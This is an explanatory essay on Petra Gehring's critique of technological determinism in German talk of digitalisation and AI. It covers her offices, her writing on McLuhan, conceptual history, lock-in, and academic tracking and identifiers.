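# Petra Gehring's critique of technological determinism in talk of digitalisation and AI

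## Petra Gehring's work and the idea of technological determinism

Petra Gehring (born 1961) is a German philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt who works on power, technology and the history of concepts. In her writing on digital technology, she argues that people often speak of "Digitalisierung" and artificial intelligence as forces to which everyone has to adapt. In fact, people make these systems, sell them and build them into institutions, and governments can make decisions about them. Gehring is arguing against what philosophers of technology call technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to the result. The term is not her own, and she does not use it, for instance, in her 2020 answers to a questionnaire about the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, although those answers bear directly on the idea.

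In German, "Digitalisierung" means both the conversion of things into digital form (scanning a card catalogue, say) and the wider social change that people attribute to digital technology. According to Seemann's *Die Geschichte der Digitalisierung in fünf Phasen* (2020), English has no equivalent word. English speakers say "technology", "internet", "artificial intelligence" or "innovation" depending on the case, and so have separate debates, while the German word took hold mainly in politics, as a collective term for all sorts of structural adjustment. The claim about English is a little overstated, since English does have "digitalisation", but the political use matters because, if the word already stands for adjustment, a minister who announces that Digitalisierung is coming has told people to adjust without giving them a reason.

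Gehring also uses a broader term, "digitality" (Digitalität), for the digital as a technical and social condition. She uses it four times in the McLuhan answers and never uses "Digitalisierung" there. Because "digitality" names a condition and "Digitalisierung" a process, it is easier to use "digitality" without saying where the digital is heading.

### Career and offices

Gehring studied philosophy, political science and law at Gießen, Marburg and Bochum. She received her doctorate from Bochum in 1992 and her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, from Hagen in 2000, according to the author's note to *Petra Gehring* (2020), her McLuhan text. She has been professor of theoretical philosophy in Darmstadt since 2002. She has long worked on technology. According to the biography on TU Darmstadt's website, she was speaker of a graduate school called Technification and Society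 until 2006 and of another called Topology of Technology until 2015.

Gehring's other constant theme is power. In 2012 she co-edited a book on Michel Foucault, the French theorist of power, listed in Universität Leipzig's *Publikationsliste Gelhard*, the list of her co-editor's works. She names "applied ethics as a political field" among her research areas. The phrase is unusual because it presents ethics as something that people do in politics, with interests and results, and not only as a set of arguments. Her history of German bioethics, *Malleable Expertise* (2024), takes that approach at length. According to Suhrkamp's *Petra Gehring*, her publisher's page, she asks when, how and why bioethics appeared in Germany and how it established itself so successfully, and she finds that parliaments, the media and protest movements played a part. A determinist would instead explain bioethics as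 ethics having to catch up with advances in biotechnology.

Digital infrastructures became prominent in Gehring's work through two posts. Infrastructure here means the systems, standards and services that other activities depend on, such as catalogues, search engines and identifiers. Since April 2020 Gehring has been scientific director of the Centre Responsible Digitality (ZEVEDI), a research network in the state of Hesse. Alexander Benlian, an information systems professor who takes part in the network, describes how it works in Maedche's *Interview with Alexander Benlian on the "Center Responsible Digitality"* (2025). Hesse founded it in 2019 and pays for most of it through the state's digital ministry. The network has a central office at TU Darmstadt but no conventional institute building. The office coordinates researchers from all the Hessian universities, who form project groups on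 subjects such as data sovereignty or algorithmic decisions at work.

Her second office is chair of the Council for Information Infrastructures (RfII), which advises Germany's federal and state governments and its research institutions on matters such as data archives and access to data. It has 24 unpaid members. In March 2025 the council confirmed her as chair for one more year, according to RfII (2025). It is uncertain whether she still held the post at the end of 2026. The council's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Rat für Informationsinfrastrukturen (RfII)* (2026), dates from May 2026, after that term had ended, and lists only the head of its office as its representative. The council was still active in November 2026, when it published new recommendations on open data, RfII's *Von der „Datenpublikation“ zum gestalteten Datenzugang* (2026).

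The register entry is a fair example of how political decisions about digital technology are made in practice, which is mostly undramatic. In February 2026 the council sent the federal research ministry a five-page comment on a draft law about researchers' access to data held by public bodies. The draft provides for a new German centre for microdata, the detailed individual records behind official statistics. Someone has to decide whether to create the centre, who may use it and which records they may link. Gehring has helped to advise on digital systems in her public roles, so she knows how such decisions come about. She also has a professional stake in the idea that good advice can change them.

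### Technological determinism, strong and weak

People who say that a technology "cannot be stopped" may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology has one path and that society follows it. Someone could accept the first part, believing that certain inventions were bound to come once their components existed, and still think that societies were free to use them in very different ways. A determinist in the full sense believes that both the inventions and their social consequences were inevitable.

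The weaker claim is that systems are costly to abandon once an institution has built them into its work. Economists call this lock-in. The claim is often true, but it doesn't imply that technology is bound to develop in a particular direction.

When a university's leadership says that it "must" adopt a chatbot for students and staff, the university can still buy from one of several firms, run a model on its own machines, restrict the service to certain departments, or wait. Each option has drawbacks, and the technology doesn't dictate any of them. On the strong claim, though, the decision has already been made elsewhere. Universities are going to work this way, and the only open question is how quickly this one does so.

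Now suppose that it signs a contract, connects the chatbot to its login and course platform, trains its staff and rewrites its examination rules. Three years later a rival product would save it €100,000 a year, but the move would cost €600,000 in new connections and retraining. In general, a move that costs $S$ once and saves $d$ a year pays off within $T$ years only if

$$d \cdot T > S$$

With these invented figures that takes more than six years, so a university that plans four years ahead will stay where it is. Its leaders may again say that they "must", and this time they will be partly right. But the constraint came from the contract and the work that followed, and $S$ was close to zero before the university signed. The weaker claim is therefore a reason to take the first decision seriously and to bargain over export formats and notice periods while that is still easy. Someone who read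 the same facts as a strong claim would see no point in bargaining.

The determinist's best reply is that competition leaves no single university a real choice. If every other university offers a chatbot, the one that refuses may lose students, so the outcome is the same as if technology had dictated it. I think this reply deserves more credit than critics of determinism usually give it, at least for a small institution with little money.

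However, it describes competition among institutions, and that competition has rules. Ministries set budgets and accreditation standards, and universities can buy jointly or agree on common terms. Universities may therefore have choices together that none of them has alone.

One can reject the strong claim without accepting the opposite view, that technology is a neutral tool under its user's full control. The chatbot in the example makes some habits easy and others awkward, and its supplier can change it overnight.

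### Reading a political word

Technological determinism usually appears as a narrative rather than as a thesis that someone defends. Such a narrative is a shared story about where a development comes from and where it must lead, and it makes some decisions look necessary. In one such story, technology advances steadily from lower to higher forms. *Digitalisierungsnarrative und Arbeitspraxis*, a study of digitalisation and work, counters this story with historical findings that much of what people present as new under the "buzzword" of digitalisation is not so new. Another story is that there is no alternative. The media scholar Jan Distelmeyer writes that this claim has been rather successful, and that it leaves open only which form of computerisation people would like. His remarks appear in Bexte and Leeker's *Ein Medium namens McLuhan* (2020), which also contains Gehring's answers.

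Gehring's training in conceptual history (Begriffsgeschichte) suits this material. Conceptual historians trace who used a word over time, which rival word they used it against, and what it came to include. Gehring was managing co-editor of one of the field's main works, the *Historisches Wörterbuch der Philosophie*, a dictionary of philosophical terms published between 1971 and 2007. The historian Reinhart Koselleck gave a well-known example of this method. German writers used to speak of advances in the plural, in this art or that science. Late in the eighteenth century they began to speak of "progress" in the singular, and could then describe it as marching on, demanding sacrifices and leaving people behind. "Digitalisierung" can be studied in the same way. When a file is scanned, someone scans it and someone pays for it, but writers who group thousands of such acts under one noun no longer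 mention those people.

Metaphorology is the study of what metaphors let people think and what they keep out of view. In Maedche's interview, Benlian calls digital transformation a "tectonic, paradigmatic shift". This likens it to an earthquake, which people can prepare for by building more solidly but do not cause and cannot vote on. Even someone who is not a determinist can easily slip into this metaphor, as Benlian does while also speaking of actively shaping the transformation. A scholar trained in metaphorology will want to know who uses the word "Digitalisierung" and what they gain by using it.

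Gehring's work on such questions is scattered across essays, edited volumes, interviews and talks, including a 2024 essay on "auxiliary" digital tools in the humanities and a 2022 volume on data sovereignty. *Browse by Person* in TUprints, her university's repository, also lists a 2024 article for engineers on data sharing, "Is It All About An 'Openness' Economy?", whose title uses quotation marks to call the word "openness" into question.

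Gehring has also hosted the podcast *Digitalgespräch* for ZEVEDI since May 2021, with Marlene Görger, a physicist and philosopher. In each episode they talk to an expert about one subject, and ZEVEDI lists "lifting the fog of big buzzwords" as one of the podcast's aims. The guests have included a central banker on crypto tokens, the head of an internet industry association on the Frankfurt exchange point DE-CIX, and a specialist in electronic waste. Kristina Sinemus, the minister whose department funds ZEVEDI, was the guest in December 2021. The guests' views are their own, but the choice of subjects fits Gehring's approach of breaking "the digital" down into cables, contracts, raw materials and the people who deal with them.

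### The answers on McLuhan

McLuhan, a Canadian who became famous in the 1960s, taught that media change people more through their form than through their content. Readers often take this for determinism. Olga Goriunova, another contributor to Bexte and Leeker's book, speaks of "media determinism" in McLuhan's work but does not find in it a gloomy view of people as powerless.

In 2019 the editors put three questions to their contributors, and Gehring's answers fill four pages. Asked what role McLuhan plays for her today, she replies that he plays none and never did. She finds his aim of making clear how things function as media sensible, but not the execution. She cites his remark that a city, like a ship, is a collective extension of the fortress of our skin. After more than ten years of urban research, in which she was looking for definitions of the city, she finds this neither clever nor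 stimulating. His main book, *Understanding Media*, reads to her like a collection of badly matched and often contradictory aphorisms. She objects to McLuhan's loose metaphors and weak theory but does not accuse him of determinism, so it would be wrong to cite her answers as an attack on it.

Her third answer comes closer. The editors had reused a question from 2007: which areas of our culture will be spared the influence of the computer in the coming years? Several contributors accept the question and answer that none will be. Gehring first criticises its wording. She points out that "computer" means a calculating machine, so whoever asked the question pictured a box that calculates and then "influences" its surroundings, as if contaminating them. For Gehring, this picture misses the general character of digital technology, since digitality is a "style". It also hides the technology's real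 power, which she locates where the technology has become infrastructure and therefore invisible.

Gehring combines conceptual history and metaphor criticism in a few lines, and her argument has a practical consequence. On her account, the more important moment may be when a library changes its search system or a ministry settles on a standard, and leaving starts to get harder. Someone who fears a box may not notice that moment, because they are watching for the box to arrive.

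Gehring acknowledges the technology's effects. Digitality, she writes, creates new forms of value, with data as capital, and brings commerce into areas where there was nothing to exploit before. These sentences present digitality as the agent, much as the people she criticises do with "Digitalisierung" in their speeches, and a strict reader could hold that against her. But she then names an economic order, "data capitalism", and replaces the editors' question with the question of which areas of our culture people will be able to wrest from it. She hopes that science, politics and the constitutional state will be among them, but gives no reasons for expecting this.

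## What the words "Digitalisierung" and "artificial intelligence" refer to

When Gehring criticised the question about the computer's influence, she was objecting to one outdated picture of the computer, the box that calculates. She describes a series of such pictures in a later essay, *Why is there a lot to be said in favour of ...* (Gehring, 2024), published in English and German in the first issue of *Philosophy & Digitality*, a journal hosted in Cologne. She argues that people still largely fail to understand the "so-called digital transformation" because its appearance changes very fast and even philosophers have only partly faced the difficulties with its basic concepts.

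### From calculating machine to chatbot

On Gehring's account, digital technology in the mid-twentieth century meant computing, and the computer was a machine for calculating. It then became information and communication technology, and theorists came to see it as a "medium". Later, people pictured it as a network, as a jumble of codes, algorithms and sensors, or as the art of analysing and simulating with huge amounts of data. After that it was a "neural" technology (Gehring adds a sceptical "possibly somehow"), then a token of value, on the blockchain and elsewhere, and most recently a "babbling chatbot".

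She gives no dates after the first and cites no evidence, but advertisements support the beginning of the series. Aulenbacher, Friedl and colleagues (2024), in *Digitalisierung und Arbeitsorganisation*, reproduce several from *Die Wirtschaft*, an Austrian business magazine. One from 1970 praises an office machine as not much bigger than the reader's head but much faster. Another criticises bosses who let a Herr Wagner spend his time on calculations that machines could do, when he could be thinking, which no machine can do. By 2000 the magazine was promising that a salesman could get online from an Alpine pasture if there was a telephone socket, though it still called the computer an "electronic brain". The old images remained as new ones were added. Gehring calls the result "summative", meaning that people who try to say what the digital is can only add another item to a list.

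Gehring's explanation is that our image of digitality follows the product lines of the technology markets. In the English version, the image "lags behind" them. In the German version, *Warum spricht viel für ...* (Gehring 2024), it runs after them, which is closer to how customers behave. The explanation fits tokens and chatbots well, since companies were selling both when people began to picture the digital in those terms. It fits the network less well, because engineers built the early internet with public money, years before anyone sold access to households.

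"Artificial intelligence" appears in the series only as the "neural" technology and as the chatbot, but the term covers more than these. Daniel Martin Feige, a philosopher at the art academy in Stuttgart, begins a lecture on language models by distinguishing analytical from generative AI, and systems that process symbols from "connectionist" ones, which consist of networks of artificial neurons. A bank's fraud detector and a chatbot that writes wedding speeches are both AI, so someone who announces that AI will change the town hall has told us very little about which systems it will buy.

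### The missing basic concept

Gehring considers several concepts that could hold such a list together even if the products kept changing, and finds that none does. She doubts that "information" is the key concept. She says people imagine it as a near-material made of signals, comparable to the processes inside living cells. People now associate algorithm, code and data with what machines do among themselves, but none of these concepts has become dominant. "Digitisation" in the strict sense means translating a complicated syntax into simple and ultimately binary circuits. It seems more general, but she finds it hard to relate to the other concepts, and it covers a great deal, since even a barcode digitises. She says "infrastructures" is now emerging as the new universal buzzword. This is a little awkward for her, because in her McLuhan answers she located the technology's real power in infrastructure,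 and she was chairing a council named after it.

The public use of the word "Digitalisierung" needs explaining. A minister who uses it doesn't mean that some problem is computable, so Alan Turing's 1936 definition of what a machine of this kind can compute doesn't explain it, though a computer scientist could fairly say that Turing dealt with the main question about the technical concept. Others in the field share Gehring's complaint. In an interview in the same issue of the journal, Geiger (2024) remarks that people often use "digitization" and "digitality" rather vaguely.

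Gehring's list of images ends with black boxes. A great deal of digital technology is opaque, she writes, and it is becoming a new "second nature". Hegel and later the critical theorists used this phrase for customs and institutions that people have made but experience as facts of nature. Her German wording distinguishes more sharply than the English between what nobody has seen through ("Undurchschautes") and what nobody can see through ("Undurchschaubares"). Disclosure can help with the first kind of opacity, as when a public authority asks a supplier for a pricing formula. It helps much less with a large neural network, because even the engineers who trained it cannot fully explain a particular answer.

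### From an unstable word to a hidden decision

Gehring doesn't discuss sentences of the form "digitalisation demands X" in the essay. Her observations lead to a conclusion about them only with two further steps:

1. People have used "digital" for a series of very different things, from calculating machines to chatbots. (Gehring)
2. Their image of it follows what technology companies are selling. (Gehring)
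3. No basic concept, such as information or data, holds the series together. (Gehring)
4. Many of the systems are opaque and come to look like a second nature. (Gehring)
5. A list of products has no aim and so cannot demand anything. A demand arises only when someone wants a particular result and picks a particular product to get it. (Reconstruction)
6. Whoever says that digitalisation demands X therefore leaves out who wanted the result and who picked the product. (Reconstruction)

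Suppose a town says digitalisation requires it to close the counter at its registry office. "Digitalisation" might have meant a database in 1995, a web portal in 2010, and a chatbot today. In each case the council, not the technology, decides to close the counter, perhaps to save two salaries. It could have bought the same portal and kept the counter open on Tuesdays for people who can't use the portal.

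Gehring comes closest to the last step in a commentary in Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie's *Faktor Mensch* (2023), where she criticises a 2020 paper on digital change by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research. The paper divides researchers into "enablers" from mathematics and computer science and "user disciplines", meaning all the other disciplines. She objects that, in this picture, computer science puts itself at the head of a movement and everyone else has to catch up. In her view, the other disciplines did not ask for the solutions on offer, and their need for them becomes apparent only when one thinks like a computer scientist. The practical message, she says, is that anyone who wants to promote digitality should fund computer science. Here she does name who gains from a supposed necessity. She is a professor of philosophy, so her own discipline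 is among those that would lose.

### What a vague word cannot prove

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which is weaker than it looks. A process can be real and hard to steer even if the word for it is unclear. Fire burned people for centuries before they agreed on what heat was. "Inflation" covers millions of separate price rises, each of them somebody's decision, and a finance minister who knew about every one might still be unable to stop them. To reach step 6, one has to show that somebody had an alternative in the particular case, which can't be done by studying the word. The argument does shift the burden of proof, because the town has to say which product and which aim it means before anyone need accept its "must".

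Competition can leave a single university with little choice, and it is also a problem for the last step. For example, two accountancy firms might share a market and each earn €100,000 a year. A new program costs €10,000 a year. The table gives each firm's earnings after paying for it, in thousands of euros, with firm A first.

| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy** | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
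| **A buys** | 120, 70 | 90, 90 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by buying (120 instead of 100, or 90 instead of 70), and the same holds for B. Both buy, and both end up €10,000 poorer than if neither had. Each firm decided to buy, but neither chose this outcome, and each can fairly say it had little choice.

Step 6 is therefore wrong if it implies that one person chose X. A weaker version holds, because the firms, like the universities, may together have choices that neither has alone, though two firms in one town can agree more easily than thousands in forty countries.

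Gehring acknowledges this kind of pressure in the 2023 commentary. She writes that schools and universities, which are funded by taxes and cannot expect larger budgets, are becoming massively dependent on outside markets, and that research projects face austerity and perhaps even shipwreck ("Havarie"). She calls these constraints economic and does not suggest in the passage that a better vocabulary would remove them.

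### Fifty years of Austrian magazines

Researchers can also count how often people speak of technology as a necessity. Aulenbacher and colleagues, at the University of Linz, collected 545 articles and advertisements about technology at work from six sample years between 1970 and 2020. Of these, 408 came from *Die Wirtschaft* and 137 from *Arbeit & Wirtschaft*, which Austria's trade unions and chambers of labour publish together. They coded each item for 44 narrative elements, such as job losses or easier work, and used principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few dimensions, to map similar items close together. The map's main axis runs from "technology dependence", where the texts present innovation as a pure necessity that needs no debate, to social policy, where people argue about its consequences. The second axis runs from optimising work to making it more flexible.

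In 1970 and 1980 the debate centred on social policy and optimisation. A 1970 article in the unions' magazine asked whether people could steer technology on to "human-friendly" paths, or whether technical progress had its own laws that would prevent this. By 1990 the debate had moved towards technology dependence, with the two magazines broadly moving together. The unions' magazine no longer demanded a say for unions in technical innovation. It presented technical change as necessary, arguing that firms that refused it would fall behind and lose even more jobs, which is the accountants' problem described from the workers' side. The emphasis moved to flexible work in 2000 and 2010, and social policy gained ground again in 2020.

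This supports Gehring's general approach, since talk of necessity evidently has a history and doesn't simply grow as the machines improve. One weakness in the evidence is that the "technology dependence" end of the axis consists only of the opposites of the elements at the other end. An advertisement that praises a calculator and never mentions job losses may fall at that end without claiming that anything is inevitable, and *Die Wirtschaft* carried many advertisements and short product reports until 1990. The Vienna Chamber of Labour also paid for the study and published it. And the researchers state in their introduction that technology does not determine the future of work, so this is a premise of the study and can't count as a result.

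Their material on working from home is better evidence against strong determinism. The internet had made it possible by 2000, and the magazines sometimes wrote about it as inevitable, yet it remained marginal until the pandemic rules of 2020. Employers had worried about data protection and suspected that staff at home would not do their work. The researchers also recall Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two radiology departments that introduced new CT scanners. In both, the technicians gained standing because they understood the machines better than the doctors did, but only one department became more decentralised.

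To study the present day, the team interviewed people in an IT company, in elder care and in platform work, where freelancers find jobs through websites such as Upwork. In its promotional material, the IT company tells customers that digitalisation will make them fit for the future and that they may lose market share without it. One video presents cloud computing as the remedy, and elsewhere the researchers found much the same story about machine learning or quantum computing. This fits Gehring's second step very closely, because customers are told they must adopt the technology whichever product is being sold. The company's own employees, meanwhile, were struggling with outdated systems and too many tools. Some care homes had pioneering technology while others lacked wifi, and only a few platform workers enjoyed the flexibility that the platforms advertise.

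The study's example of "Industrie 4.0" complicates her argument, because although a vague word may hide a decision, it can also help the people affected join the discussion. A few engineers and business figures in Germany coined the term in the early 2010s for networked production and a supposed fourth industrial revolution. The idea was so imprecise that all sorts of organisations could adopt it. Trade unions responded with "Arbeit 4.0" (work 4.0), which they used to raise questions about employment and the welfare state.

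### Stronger machines

If machines themselves decide, it becomes harder to say who decided. Gehring and four co-editors touched on this in their editorial to *Steuern und Regeln*, the 2019 volume of the Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie. They write that granting autonomy to algorithmic processes and allowing them to "surprise us" is a conspicuous part of the pathos of machine learning. People do the granting and allowing, so this wording implies that the machine's autonomy comes from its users. But the editors also say that where people and systems share in an action, the question of who counts as a subject needs a new and more careful answer. They do not deny that machines act, and because they wrote the editorial jointly, it cannot settle what Gehring herself thinks.

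Gehring's own remarks are mostly about fashion. In the 2024 essay she notes that everyone is talking about generative AI and prompting, and that the next avant-gardes are sure to follow. In the German version she predicts that a "machine philology" will soon study "texts" (her quotation marks) that arise only when computers interact autonomously. In the 2023 commentary she is sceptical of the promise to make algorithms explainable, because explaining how an algorithm works would then replace the specialist's judgement of whether its result is good.

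The description of AI as a "babbling chatbot" is outdated. The evaluation group METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling within months.

Gehring is less dismissive than her adjective suggests, however, because she goes on to say that the chatbot has such a gigantic mass of "Performanzen" behind it that its user is in effect dealing with an archive of "world knowledge". The English version has "performance", which sounds like computing power, but the German plural more naturally means individual acts of speaking and writing.

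Gehring's argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. The first four steps are about words, markets and opacity, and an AI agent that works alone for a day just adds another image to the list and another product to the market. The last two steps get harder to apply, since an agent may now compare the suppliers and draft the contract, but somebody still gave it the task and the budget. Progress in AI weakens her position mainly through competition. If the program in the example becomes much better, the firm that refuses it may fall to €40,000 instead of €70,000, which makes its freedom to refuse less useful. Progress also weakens one common charge of hype, that the product will not do what the seller promises, but Gehring's main complaint is that people adopt new tools in haste and without a question of their own.

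Feige at first seems more exposed on this point because he, unlike Gehring, needs a claim about what machines are. His 2025 critique starts from the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, and his lecture begins with what language models lack. He argues that their expressions have no meaning and that they have no proper relation to the world. In his view, they "don't give a damn" and don't know what they are talking about. He then turns to mind and forms of life, and then to "counter-engineering", a practical critique of AI. METR's measurements don't refute his claim about machines, because a system might finish a long and difficult task and still, on his view, mean nothing by its words. But if a town replaces its clerks with such a system, Feige's claim won't help the residents find out who made the decision or who profits, while Gehring's questions might. If the residents had all been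 consulted and had chosen the machine, Gehring's argument about unstable words would add nothing, but Feige could still say what they had lost.

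## Digital tools and infrastructures in research

In the last part of her 2024 essay, Gehring turns from the meaning of "digital" to philosophers' everyday work and complains about tools that people adopt in haste. She proposes "auxiliary digitality", meaning that digital tools in the humanities should serve the questions and methods that scholars already have. Her German adjective, "hilfswissenschaftlich", corresponds to the noun "Hilfswissenschaften" (auxiliary sciences), which historians use for skills such as reading old handwriting or dating seals. Medievalists need these skills, but the skills don't determine what medievalists want to know.

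### From the question to the tool

Gehring writes that the way from a tool to a research question is long, and that scholars do better to start from the question and the method, work out what a tool would have to do, and only then look for one. Suppose a scholar wants to know whether Kant's first readers took "Kritik" to mean fault-finding. She needs reliably dated reviews and letters from the 1780s, from many libraries. A search tool that covers obscure journals would help her, but a program that sorts Kant's own works into clusters of words would not, however well it runs. Gehring writes that for people whose work consists of reading, programs of this second kind, which treat a text as a bag of words, will at first be about as useful as a paperweight.

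Gehring argues that the digital humanities, the field that applies computing to subjects such as literature and history, have mostly started from the tool. Textual scholars first declared a revolution in media, with clickable links instead of print, and worked mainly on editing. They then declared a revolution in method and turned to analysing masses of data through counting and visualisation. Scholars in a "third wave" now ask whether computation is a condition of knowledge, or even of being human. Gehring advises scholars to stay out of this race for ever more advanced tools. Research, she says, can't mean being a test user for software developed for purposes remote from the discipline. A test user starts with the product and then looks for a use for it, just as technological determinism assumes that technology comes first and people adapt to it.

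Gehring still sees digital tools as an invitation to experiment, though she concedes that scholars lack explicit methods for building them into their work and showing that they were worth using. Her view of cooperation is more likely to annoy people. She calls the demand for interdisciplinarity "at eye level" misleading, because it would leave no auxiliary tasks. A year earlier she had objected when the DFG classed the humanities as "user disciplines" behind computer science, and now she gives computer science the helper's role. That is defensible when the research question comes from the humanities, but a computer scientist with their own question could fairly expect the same help in return.

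### Search, audio and joint writing

Search is the first of Gehring's three examples. She wants to search faster, more widely and in more remote places, ideally without a service tracking what identified users do. General search tools matter more to her than specialised databases, especially those on a single author. She finds the state of online catalogues deplorable, and complains that even digital humanities projects seem to rely on commercial search engines when they could be developing a way to find sources across all of science. She has no use for an all-in-one "work environment" or an AI assistant that summarises texts.

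Dirk Lewandowski, who studies search engines at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, discussed the commercial side of search with Gehring and Görger on *Digitalgespräch* in January 2025. According to *Much more than Technology*, ZEVEDI's notes on the episode, there are only a few search engines because collecting online content and judging its relevance takes enormous effort. Their users are a means to an end, not the customers, and Lewandowski considers Google's dominance bad for search. A scholarly index would be far smaller than an index of the web, but it would still need funding every year, including after project grants run out.

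Gehring's second example is audio. Much of philosophers' work is talking, and she thinks they could do much more with recording, editing, transcription and automated translation. They could document even informal shop talk, and perhaps develop a new oral culture.

The third is joint writing. Gehring wants more than "Google Docs". Co-authors might spend time together in virtual libraries, or publish as a collective without identifying themselves individually. She "dreams" of undermining ("unterlaufen") all the tracking that research is exposed to. Her targets are software that monitors people (in which she includes most video-conferencing systems), author identifiers such as ORCID, and tools that measure individual performance. She wants "a free formlessness of theory production" instead.

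The second and third examples conflict, and Gehring doesn't discuss this. A transcript of shop talk records who said what, so a doctoral student who knows she is being recorded may keep a half-formed objection to herself. Such objections are much of what makes shop talk useful. The group could keep its own files and delete them after a month, but it would need tools that allow this.

### How an identifier becomes a measurement

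ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number, so that databases can tell one Anna Müller from another. Gehring objects to the duty "to personalize every activity as an 'achievement'", which she says applies by default in the digital world. She doesn't explain how such a duty comes about. It could happen like this:

1. A journal adds a field for the number to its submission form, to stop mixing up authors, and makes the field compulsory because a half-filled database is of little use.
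2. The publisher passes the number on with each article's title and date, and the article turns up in the author's profile without the author doing anything.
3. A university buys software that gathers these profiles, because its staff are tired of typing publication lists for the annual report.
4. The lists are now complete and in one format, so the software can count them, and an administrator adds a column with a total for each person.
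5. An appointments committee with 80 applications sorts them by that column. Reading three articles by each candidate, at an hour per article, would take 240 hours.
6. Younger scholars hear about this and spend their time on work that gets a number.

Each step in this chain was a decision, although everyone had a sensible reason and nobody ordered philosophers to treat thinking as output. The journal could have made the field optional, and the committee could have banned the column until it had a shortlist.

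Abolishing the identifier would not obviously help. The committee would still have 80 applications, and might judge them by the names of supervisors and universities instead. An identifier also protects people who change their names or whose names have several spellings. Gehring's case is stronger against steps 4 and 5 than against the identifier itself. Collective authorship has worked before. French mathematicians have published as "Nicolas Bourbaki" since the 1930s, but they generally also had careers under their own names.

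### What publishers record

Gehring had already attacked tracking in *Wissenschaftlertracking* (2021), an article for a magazine read by German academics. It describes how large publishers have moved from selling content to selling data on what researchers do. When she reads an article in *Nature*, about 70 tools track who she is, how she clicks and how fast she types. Unless readers change the default settings, which takes knowledge and time, the data flow to international companies more or less in real time. She introduces this with the phrase "Unerbittlicher Zug der Zeit" (the relentless march of the times), which is clearly ironic because she goes on to name those responsible.

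They include the academic libraries, the DFG, the federal research ministry and the negotiators of DEAL, the German project for national licences with Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. Neither of the two contracts DEAL had signed by then had a clause protecting users. In Gehring's view, people misread digital change as a primarily technical matter and failed to see the fight over profitable markets. Here she comes closest to describing technological determinism (the report's term) as a practical mistake with harmful consequences. Asking whether academic freedom in the digital sphere is inevitably over, she answers that path dependencies plainly exist but not everything is lost. The contracts can be renegotiated, and researchers should take part.

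Gehring wrongly claims that open access under these arrangements becomes limited to users of academic libraries. Articles that German authors publish under DEAL are free to readers everywhere, and only the publishers' closed articles require a subscription.

Her main source was a paper by the DFG's library committee, which revised it after her article appeared. The revised version, *Datentracking in der Wissenschaft* (2021), explains that publishers embed code from outside companies in their pages. This code can read which text a visitor has open, what they search for and where they go next. Because many platforms embed code from the same companies, those companies can connect a person's reading across publishers. The figure of 70 tools comes from a test that the biologist Björn Brembs posted on Twitter.

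There is better evidence that publishers collect such data than that they sell them. The committee's example of a sale is LexisNexis's $16.8 million contract to supply personal data to the US immigration agency ICE. LexisNexis belongs to the same group as Elsevier, but the committee could only suspect that data on researchers' reading reach other parts of the group, since publishers don't disclose their practices. Elsevier told the committee that it doesn't use the data universities keep in Pure, its research administration software. Two other organisations denied any part in spyware for libraries, and the committee removed their names. Gehring goes further than these cases support when she writes flatly that publishers sell the data.

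Katrin Stump, who chaired the committee, was a guest on *Digitalgespräch* in August 2021. ZEVEDI's notes on her episode, *Data carriers, data services, data traces*, contrast libraries, where researchers meet staff in person, with publishers, who get to know researchers through tracking. The resulting profiles can become a commodity and may also interest governments. Libraries were still struggling with this tracking in 2024. *Perspektive der Bibliotheken* (Ludwig, 2024) reports that they protect usage data in their own systems as standard, but that tracking is an unwelcome topic in licence negotiations with publishers.

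### The council's recommendations

The Council for Information Infrastructures (RfII) made its own proposals under Gehring's chairmanship, in more moderate language. For *Nutzung und Verwertung von Daten im wissenschaftlichen Raum* (2021), it examined just over forty data services, without claiming that they were representative. It found no general answer to whether public or commercial services suit research better, and recommended choosing whichever fits the purpose best. Its one firm exception was that the public sector must guarantee a permanent basic service for searching, finding and preserving data. The council also wants to rule out one-sided dependence through lock-in or monopoly, and it calls the primacy of research method non-negotiable, a position close to auxiliary digitality.

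One of its cases shows that a community can rescue a service. The US National Science Foundation had paid for most of the Protein Data Bank, a collection of molecular structures, since the 1970s. When the funding ended, an international consortium of four regional databases took over in 2003, and the data are still free. The council doubts that researchers could do the same if a commercial service collapsed, and it thinks later price rises are an even greater risk.

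The council's position is hard to reconcile with that of its chair, Gehring, on two points. The council wants to protect scientific competition, which it describes as a contest for reputation based on authorship, and a collective that publishes without names opts out of that contest. The council also notes good reasons for asking users to identify themselves. For instance, the German Reference Corpus can offer its texts to registered researchers only because of more than 200 licence agreements. A service can check whether readers are entitled to access without recording what they read, so Gehring could accept such checks and still oppose the recording, but her phrase "all tracking" doesn't distinguish between them.

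Later recommendations were mainly about money. Netzwerk Universitätsmedizin's *RfII publishes position paper on the future of scientific information infrastructures* reports that in July 2025 the council called for a commitment to run shared data infrastructures in the long term and for funding in stages, to get beyond isolated projects. KonsortSWD's *RatSWD Statement on the Development of the NFDI* (2026) records that the council also recommended making the National Research Data Infrastructure permanent. Gehring's search example depends more on this kind of support than her dream of undermining ORCID does.

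### Whether new tools bring new questions

Gehring supports her doubts about digital humanities with hearsay that digital editions of great philosophers have "miserable" usage figures. She takes this as a sign that the editions don't match the way philosophers work, but she gives no number. Even a low number would need to be compared with use of the printed volumes, and an edition that 200 specialists consult every week may do more for scholarship than one that 20,000 people open once. Editors could measure usage by counting page views without identifying anyone, so gathering the evidence she needs wouldn't require the tracking she opposes.

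Defenders of digital methods also argue that new tools open up new questions. *Philosophical Digitality Research*, a conversation between Geiger, Gramelsberger and colleagues, took place in May 2023, too early to address Gehring's critique, but its participants disagree about the same problem. Gabriele Gramelsberger, a philosopher of science in Aachen, says that only a fraction of philosophy's questions are about interpretation, and that large collections of text allow a different kind of conceptual analysis. She calls Aristotle's *Politics*, which compares over 100 forms of government, one of the best works of digital humanities. Sybille Krämer is more cautious. She says that data-driven methods make sense only for large bodies of material, which few questions in philosophy involve. She makes an exception for the authorship of John Stuart Mill's ethical writings, where researchers used letters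 by his wife and her daughter to identify passages that Mill did not write.

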